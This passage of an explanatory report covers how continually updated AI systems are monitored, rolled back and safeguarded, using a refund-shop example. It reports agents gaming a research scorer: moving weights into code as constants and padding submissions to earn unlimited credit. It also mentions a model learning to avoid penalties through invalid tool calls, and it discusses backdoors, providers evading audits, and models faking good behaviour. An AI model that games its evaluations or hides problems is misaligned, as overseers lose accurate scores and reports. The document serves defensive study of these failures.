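| **Craftax** | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 100% |

The outcome rule had an advantage because Cao and colleagues defined failure in almost the same way. Its results still show that a one-line check would have caught most of the failures that the agents' own checks missed. But the rule needs a visible outcome, and an AppWorld program can't check whether its report is correct. The general monitor reacts to any change, harmful or not. It was useless in Craftax because it raised an alarm on 68% of the days when nothing had changed.

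Cao and colleagues also tried a CUSUM detector on task progress, but it missed 67% of failures in a larger set of Seaquest runs. This may be because a normal game has only about two successes, so the running total is based on very little data.

The programs' own checks missed so much because their coverage was too narrow. In the game Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers, one program checked that the number of divers on board rose whenever the submarine reached a diver. When the researchers made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never produced a result. Rescues fell from 3.6 a game to zero without an alarm. The refund shop could make the same mistake by checking only that every refund matches an order, which would not detect that the assistant had stopped paying refunds altogether.

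The agents could usually repair the failures once they were called on. Without being told what had changed, Codex repaired most of the failures that had raised no alarm: 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs written without checks. Two weaker models could rarely repair the online service, so better detection would have helped them much less.

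Cao and colleagues used their recordings to estimate the value of ten days' work in Seaquest when the environment changed before the fourth day. Failing programs achieved 35% of the normal total if nothing called the agent, 46% if their own checks called it, and 81% if the general monitor did. A perfect repairer that still relied on the programs' own checks would have added only one percentage point to the 46%. Even counting the losses from needless alarms, the general monitor remained the better choice in the online service unless each call meant losing more than 3.7 days' work.

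Codex's checks missed far fewer failures when it was told what they were for. In a new experiment, an extra paragraph told Codex that nobody would be watching and that only a failed check could call the agent back. The share of missed failures fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. All 16 of the new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening, which none of the programs written without the paragraph did. In AppWorld, the new programs compared different ways of getting the same information, much like a metamorphic test.

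This result surprised Cao and colleagues, who had predicted that Codex would still miss many failures. Three open models given the same paragraph in AppWorld still missed between 84% and 100% of failures. Asking for more checks isn't enough either. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged games.

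The percentages are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures in one Seaquest set. Allowing for this, the 95% interval for the share of failures that Codex's own checks missed is 32% to 71% in Seaquest and 13% to 91% in Kangaroo. The whole interval is above 50% only in AppWorld. For AppWorld, the researchers chose their definition of failure after two earlier definitions had produced too few cases, but they settled on it before repeating the study with 16 new programs. Those programs' checks missed 95% of failures.

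The study is also closer to the problem of a stale model than a bad update, because the environment changed while the program stayed the same. A failure had to halve performance over ten runs, so the results provide little evidence about triggers that appear once in a million requests.

### Comparing two versions directly

If the shop still has yesterday's version, it can compare it with the current one instead of waiting for failures. Researchers call this *model diffing*. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares it to version control, which lets programmers review what changed without rereading all the code. Model diffing can reveal a change that nobody thought to test for, unlike an ordinary test, which has to be designed for a particular problem.

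One method is to give both versions the same prompts and ask another language model to describe how their answers differ. For the refund assistant, it might report that the new version gives refunds more readily when a customer sounds upset. Another method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many *features*, of which only a few are active at a time. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that an improved version of the first method performed about as well as the second and usually found more abstract differences. The shop could therefore start with the first method, which is simpler, but it will only find differences that show up in answers to the chosen prompts, and those prompts probably won't include a rare trigger.

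Methods based on internal activity can combine the two versions in different ways. A *crosscoder* joins their activity into one long list and learns features that describe both. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this with a sparse autoencoder trained on the difference alone:

$$\Delta a = a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{old}}, \qquad f = \text{ReLU}(W\Delta a + b).$$

Here $f$ lists the strength of each feature, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose three activity values are (5.0, 3.0, 0.2) in the old version and (5.0, 3.0, 0.5) in the new one. A crosscoder has to describe the large shared values as well as the small change, but subtracting the old values from the new ones leaves only the change, (0, 0, 0.3). This matters for nightly updates because they leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged. According to *Delta-Crosscoder*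 (2026), existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to find the subtle changes that fine-tuning causes.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes developers will eventually be able to identify the features that make a model refuse harmful requests, perhaps 50 of them, and check after each update that they still work. This could be faster than testing thousands of prompts, and it might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. The Initiative acknowledges that the necessary tools don't exist yet, because current methods assume the model stays fixed.

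Developers would also have to check the right features. Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on harmless data. The model apparently still recognised harmful requests after it had stopped refusing them, so a test of recognition alone would not have detected the problem.

### Unannounced changes behind an interface

Many businesses rent a language model from a provider and send it requests over the internet, to an address called an *endpoint*. The provider can change the model or the software around it without telling these businesses. If the refund shop rented its model, its assistant could start behaving differently even though the shop had changed nothing.

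Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, present a cheap way to detect such changes. They repeatedly send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly even if nothing has changed, so the method compares averages from two periods:

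$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average for token $i$. It then shuffles the samples between the periods many times to see how often chance alone gives a value as large as $S$.

In tests on models with known changes, the method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Changes made with LoRA were harder to detect because they alter the model less. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

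The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. They couldn't confirm these changes. When they asked four providers about some of the earlier ones, two didn't reply and two wouldn't share details. Most endpoints also don't return probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 23% did.

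Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need only the model's answers. They look for *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. The *temperature*, $T$, sets how much randomness there is in the choice between them. If one token's score is higher by $\Delta$, the model picks it with probability

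$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}.$$

Suppose an update breaks a tie between two tokens by raising one token's score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the model would pick that token 50.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from a tie. At a temperature of 0.001, the model would pick it 99.995% of the time, so a few requests can reveal a very small change. Three answers to a prompt that is still tied will agree by chance a quarter of the time, but if the monitor uses five such prompts, the three answers will agree on every prompt only about once in 1,000 checks.

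The researchers sent five prompts to each of 53 endpoints every day for 23 days, collecting three answers to each prompt, and found lasting changes in eight endpoints. The provider Together AI's public list of changes confirmed one of them, in which requests for a Mistral model with seven billion weights had started going to a different model with 14 billion.

Neither method shows whether a change made the model better or worse, or whether new weights or new hardware caused it. A dishonest provider may also try to avoid detection. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognise test questions or mix the advertised model's answers with a substitute's. If the model's weights are public, an auditor can run a genuine copy and compare its answers with the provider's, as in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025).

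A very sensitive detector would raise an alarm after every nightly update. The shop could still use one during the day, when nothing should change, and each morning to confirm that customers are getting the version it tested.

### Anthropic's three bugs

A provider may not notice that its own service has become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. The bugs reduced the quality of the models' answers in August and September 2025.

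The first bug, on 5 August, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of users of the programming tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

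The second bug began on 25 August and occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A person who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and code might contain obvious mistakes.

The third was a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Some servers used a fast approximate method to find the most likely next tokens, and the fault made it return completely wrong ones for certain workloads. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault. Anthropic removed the workaround in late August because it thought it had fixed the underlying problem, so, as at Knight Capital, an update activated an older fault. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

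Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. It began investigating in late August, as the complaints became more frequent, and fixed or reversed the changes on its own service between 2 and 16 September. The feedback was useful because these users disliked the changes, unlike many users of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Anthropic's tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer could still be correct. Anthropic also says it relied too much on evaluations with a lot of random variation. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

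An average over all requests can hide this kind of problem. Suppose answers are normally wrong 1% of the time, but 10% of the time on the wrong kind of server. If 0.8% of requests go to those servers, the overall error rate is only 1.07%, and the shop's CUSUM detector would probably not react. A separate detector for those servers would need only about 230 labelled answers. The refund shop could keep separate totals for each server, type of claim and version of the assistant, though each extra detector would add false alarms.

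Anthropic said it would use more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added tests for unexpected characters and planned better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

### What agents report about themselves

An agent's own reports can also reveal a problem. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which agents work on research problems and a program they can't change scores their solutions. Agents exploited weaknesses in the scoring four times. In two of these cases, the agents had disclosed the exploit in their reports before Ganesan found it in the scores.

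In one task, agents had to build the smallest possible network that adds ten-digit numbers. They moved four of the network's five weights into the surrounding code as constants and reported a network with one weight. When asked what a reviewer might object to, they mentioned this change. In the other, an agent looking for dips in starlight that might reveal planets wrote in its notebook that it could earn extra credit from kinds of event for which the scorer set no maximum. It then submitted 240 supposed single dips and 39 supposed pairs.

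Ganesan describes reading the notebooks as a low-effort way to detect problems, which seems fair, but four incidents are too few to estimate how often agents disclose what they do. Ganesan also didn't systematically search the agents' records for attempts to read hidden data or escape their restrictions. Agents can report only the errors they recognise. In a later run, an agent wrote a scoring rule that ranked solutions backwards, and none of the system's checks, including an audit by a second agent, caught it.

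Asking an agent directly may reveal more than its routine checks do. Cao and colleagues gave Codex unlabelled recordings of its own Seaquest programs and asked whether the environment had changed. It answered yes for all 120 recordings of failures caused by a change and for none of the 80 from the unchanged game. Three open models did much worse on a similar task in AppWorld, noticing the change on 10% to 62% of the days when their programs failed.

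These reports may become less useful if a system trains on how people respond to them. Composer learned to avoid penalties by making invalid tool calls, and an agent that lost reward for reporting a problem could learn not to report it. The shop should therefore read its agent's reports but not use them to calculate the training reward.

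## How can the damage be limited when an error gets through?

The shop can limit the damage from an error it has missed by giving each new version to few customers at first, keeping old versions it can go back to, and restricting what the assistant can do without a clerk. The first two help only after somebody notices a failure, so they work much better for common errors than for errors with rare triggers. The restrictions apply whether or not anybody notices.

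### Staged release

In a *staged release*, a new version handles a small share of requests first and takes over the rest only if it does well. Engineers call the small trial a *canary release*. If the new refund assistant handles 1% of requests for a day, it decides 1,000 claims. An update that breaks 2% of decisions makes about 20 new mistakes in the trial, compared with 2,000 in a full release over the same day. But a fault that one request in a million triggers has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in that trial. The shop would have to continue the trial for more than eight years to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

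Someone also has to find the 20 mistakes. If clerks check their usual 1% of decisions, they look at ten of the 1,000 claims and have an 18% chance of finding at least one mistake. Checking all 1,000 would take 50 hours. It is faster to run the old version on the same claims and check only the disagreements. In the earlier example, the two versions disagreed on 70 of 1,000 cases, which clerks could check in three and a half hours.

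The shop can also run the new version on live requests without acting on its decisions. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) calls this a *shadow deployment*. It could cover all 100,000 requests in one day, which raises the chance of encountering the one-in-a-million trigger to 9.5%, and the new version would pay no wrong refunds. But clerks would have about 7,000 disagreements to check, and the shop wouldn't learn how customers respond to the new decisions.

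Canary releases work best for failures that are immediate and obvious. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. If 1% of those computers had received it first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release before it reached the rest.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta limits the damage from bad changes to ordinary software. A change goes to a few machines first, and automatic checks compare them with similar machines still running the old version. If a check fails, most of Meta's release systems restore the old version. Some checks skip the smallest trials because there is too little data, and some regressions become visible only after hours of traffic. False alarms were the main problem, because engineers learned to ignore checks that often raised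 them. A year of improvements cut the false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. The paper describes the number of serious incidents prevented each year only as "significant", so it is hard to judge how many bad changes still get through.

Trials also delay good updates, which can do more harm than the trials prevent by stopping bad ones. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that tries out every retrained model on 20% of cases, then on all of them, and restores the old model if the new one does clearly worse. The tests used eight public data streams, such as airline and electricity records, and five made by altering real ones. The score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for one retraining equalled the loss from one wrong prediction, removing the trials raised the score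 on 11 of the 13 streams.

In 22 of 30 runs on a stream with subtly corrupted data, the system rolled back a model after the corruption began. Its average score was still about 8% lower than that of a simpler system that retrained whenever a detector signalled a change. One likely reason for such results is that the trials delay each update by about 3,700 cases. The full system did beat the simpler alternatives on four streams when retraining was much more expensive.

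These were simulations on recorded data, and the score counted every mistake equally, so they are a poor guide for a shop that mainly wants to avoid one disastrous night. Such a shop can't rely on a short trial either, because a trial in January won't reveal a fault that appears on 29 February.

### What rollback needs and what it can't undo

Storing old weights is cheap. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes a weight, so a year of nightly versions needs about six terabytes. But old weights may not work with newer parts of the system. For example, an assistant may search its notes with an *embedding index*, which represents each note's meaning as a list of numbers. If an update also replaced the program that produces these lists, a restored old version could search the new index and find the wrong notes. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*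 therefore recommends storing and restoring the whole configuration together. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that logs should record which versions of the model, prompt, tools and policy were used, which would let the shop find every decision a bad version made.

A partial rollback can make things worse, as it did at Knight Capital. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's order, Knight tried to stop the unwanted trades by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders still arrived with the flag set, so those seven servers started running the old Power Peg code too.

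Even a complete rollback doesn't undo the consequences of an error. Suppose the shop discovers after ten days that the assistant has been paying for damaged sale items, and restores the version from before the fault. By then, the assistant has wrongly paid about 100 claims. It may have written notes about them that other agents have copied. The next version could also learn the same mistake from the payment records.

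Gong and colleagues propose recording each update's source and everything later derived from it. Operators could then isolate or retest the affected notes, skills and successor models, and check whether the fault returns when learning resumes. A good score on the original test doesn't prove the system has recovered, because a derived skill may still contain the fault. Removing everything derived from the bad update could also destroy useful abilities. Restoring old software also wouldn't stop harm already under way, such as a spreading power failure caused by an electricity grid's control software.

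Sadeghian and colleagues tested a way to stop a system from relearning a fault. When corrupted data causes a rollback, their system blocks retraining until 200 cases in a row look clean or a time limit expires. This helped learning resume on a data stream they designed after seeing their first results, but made no clear difference on the stream they had originally chosen.

### Keeping some parts fixed

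The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests dividing a continually learning system into stable parts, which contain its safety behaviour, and plastic parts, which learn during use. This is still only a proposal, and current models have no obvious place to make the division because their safety behaviour shares weights with everything else they have learned.

Freezing the wrong weights can also make the right behaviour impossible. Suppose the shop freezes the two-weight assistant's second weight at 1. The assistant then needs a first weight above 2.5 to refund damaged full-price items immediately, but below 1.5 to send damaged sale items to a clerk. Training can't satisfy both rules, although the weights 3 and −1 would.

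It is easier to fix something outside the model. Myllyaho and colleagues cite an electric vehicle whose software limits its speed and steering angle, whatever the learned controller outputs. The shop could similarly limit the assistant's daily spending. If the assistant normally pays 60,000 claims a day at an average of €20, it spends €1.2 million. A limit of €1.3 million would keep any extra spending on such a day to €100,000, even if nobody had foreseen what would trigger it.

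A spending limit doesn't stop ten wrong refunds of €20, though, and it can block legitimate ones. After Christmas, refunds to honest customers might reach the day's limit by lunchtime. The shop could raise the limit in advance, but someone would have to predict the number of returns. Fixed parts of the system don't adapt when prices, laws or customers change, so people have to review them.

Limits also work only if the assistant can't change them. Gong and colleagues propose letting a coding agent suggest new skills but not edit its security tests or give itself more permissions. Changes to the evaluator should need approval from an authority that those changes can't replace. The logs and the rollback mechanism need the same protection, because an update that could alter them might remove the evidence of a fault and the means of recovery. Protected parts can still have faults, which is why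 MedForge-RSI also checked its acceptance test.

### Handing control to a simpler system

Engineers can also let a simpler system take over when a complex one approaches danger. This arrangement, called the *Simplex architecture*, has a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one runs the system. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while they run.

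For example, suppose a learned controller is driving a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the safe controller can only brake. If braking reduces the speed by 5 metres per second every second, the car needs

$$\frac{20^2}{2\times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the car travels another 2 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore start braking once the obstacle is less than 42 metres away. It can return control to the learned controller when, in the words of *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the system is "safe and stable".

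This arrangement suits continual learning because the learned controller can change every night without a new safety proof. The guarantee depends only on the brakes, the monitor and the accuracy of its measurements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, emphasises that the safe controller needn't do everything the learned one does. The two should also work differently because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, copies of a learned component can share the same faults.

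The learned controller's freedom depends on the safe controller's *region of attraction*, the set of states from which engineers can show that the safe controller will bring the system back to a stable, safe state. If their calculation has to allow for a wet road, where braking reduces the speed by only 4 metres per second every second, the car needs 50 metres to stop, so the monitor takes over at 52 metres even on dry days. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, restrict the learned controller less by calculating the region for current conditions and switching between several safe controllers. They report that their system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and when the main controller had learned by imitation.

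Simplex needs a safety condition that engineers can state precisely and measure in time to act, such as a limit on speed or distance. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing methods for cars mainly deal with dangers such as collisions and leaving the road. It also checks whether a command still lets the car complete its mission, but it still relies on conditions that a computer can check, such as the remaining budget and areas the car must avoid.

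The shop can measure how much money the assistant has paid today, but not whether a customer is honest. A monitor could therefore stop a sudden surge of refunds but would miss a plausible false claim. The shop also needs a fallback that can handle the work. If clerks took over all 100,000 requests at three minutes each, the shop would need 625 of them working eight-hour shifts. A more practical fallback would be a short program that refunds items already returned to the warehouse and queues other claims.

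### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if no practical test can detect a backdoor, it may be possible to remove its effect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their method builds on Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's self-correcting programs.

Suppose a model should multiply any number from 0 to 10 by three. It does so almost perfectly, but an attacker has made it return 100 for every input between 3.9 and 4.1. To find the answer for 4, the defender picks two random inputs, say 6 and 9, and gets 18 and 27. Since the right answers lie on a straight line, the defender can extend the line through these two points back to 4:

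$$18 + \frac{4-6}{9-6}\,(27-18) = 12.$$

A random input will occasionally fall in the corrupted range, so the defender repeats the procedure and takes the median. With several input variables, the defender picks two points that lie on a straight line with the input in question, each uniformly random on its own. The attacker can choose which input to corrupt but can't predict which random points the defender will use. Asking about inputs close to 4 would be much less safe, because the attacker can corrupt all of them. Rewording a suspicious claim has the same weakness, because the attacker can corrupt the similar wordings too.

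For linear functions, this method needs no new labelled examples, and the number of questions needed doesn't grow with the number of input variables. Its main drawback is that it magnifies small errors. If the model returned 18.1 and 26.9 in the example, those errors of 0.1 would become an error of about 0.23. In the basic method, the possible error grows in proportion to the number of variables.

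The method also needs the correct answers to have a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear, polynomial or *Fourier-heavy* function. In a Fourier-heavy function, such as a shallow decision tree, a limited number of strong patterns in yes-or-no inputs determine the answer. For Fourier-heavy functions, the defender queries the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then uses trusted examples to measure their strength and build a new model.

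These proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range and that the suspect model is accurate on most of them. The defender can test the model's accuracy with random examples, but often has to assume the structure of the right answers. The method guarantees that the answer will be nearly the same as one from a clean model, so the attacker has little or no control over it, but the answer may still be wrong for some inputs.

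The shop uses a language model to understand customers' messages, and nobody has shown that this task has the necessary structure. The returns policy itself might well be a shallow decision tree, with questions such as whether the item was damaged and whether it was bought in a sale, but if the shop already had those facts for every claim, it could write the policy as an ordinary program. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work in real systems.

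### Do the safeguards fail together?

Using several safeguards helps much less if they all fail in the same circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. Most real safeguards probably fall between these extremes, like the three refund assistants with a tenth of their errors in common.

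Dung and Mai compare seven *alignment techniques*, methods for training or designing AI systems so that they don't cause harm, and seven conditions that could make them fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training. They use people's ratings, ratings from another AI model, or a weaker supervisor's answers to train a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge that the same five conditions could defeat all three:

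- The model's abilities grow very suddenly or far beyond human level.
- The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.
- Training on a narrow task makes it broadly misaligned.
- Judging an answer isn't much easier than producing one.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations.

A developer who combined these three techniques would therefore get less protection than they might expect from three. Dung and Mai think it is more promising to combine *debate*, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with *representation engineering*, which changes internal activity linked to traits such as dishonesty. In their table, only the last of the five conditions clearly threatens both techniques. But they acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two are compatible.

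These are judgements rather than measurements, and a list of shared weaknesses can't show how often two techniques would fail together. Some of the judgements are also inconsistent. One technique, *iterated amplification*, has people divide hard tasks among weaker AI systems and trains those systems on the results. The table treats it as safe from deception and from collusion between AI systems, but according to the text it may be prone to both.

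Dung and Mai expect monitoring and other controls on systems already in use to be valuable because they work so differently from training, but they don't analyse them. The shop's controls can still share weaknesses. Staged release and rollback both depend on somebody recognising a bad refund, so an error in the clerks' answer key could make both useless. The spending limit doesn't depend on the answer key, but it lets small mistakes through. All three would fail together if one bad update could raise the spending limit, approve its own release and delete the old versions. The shop can make this less likely by requiring a separate permission for each of these changes and giving no employee or agent all three.
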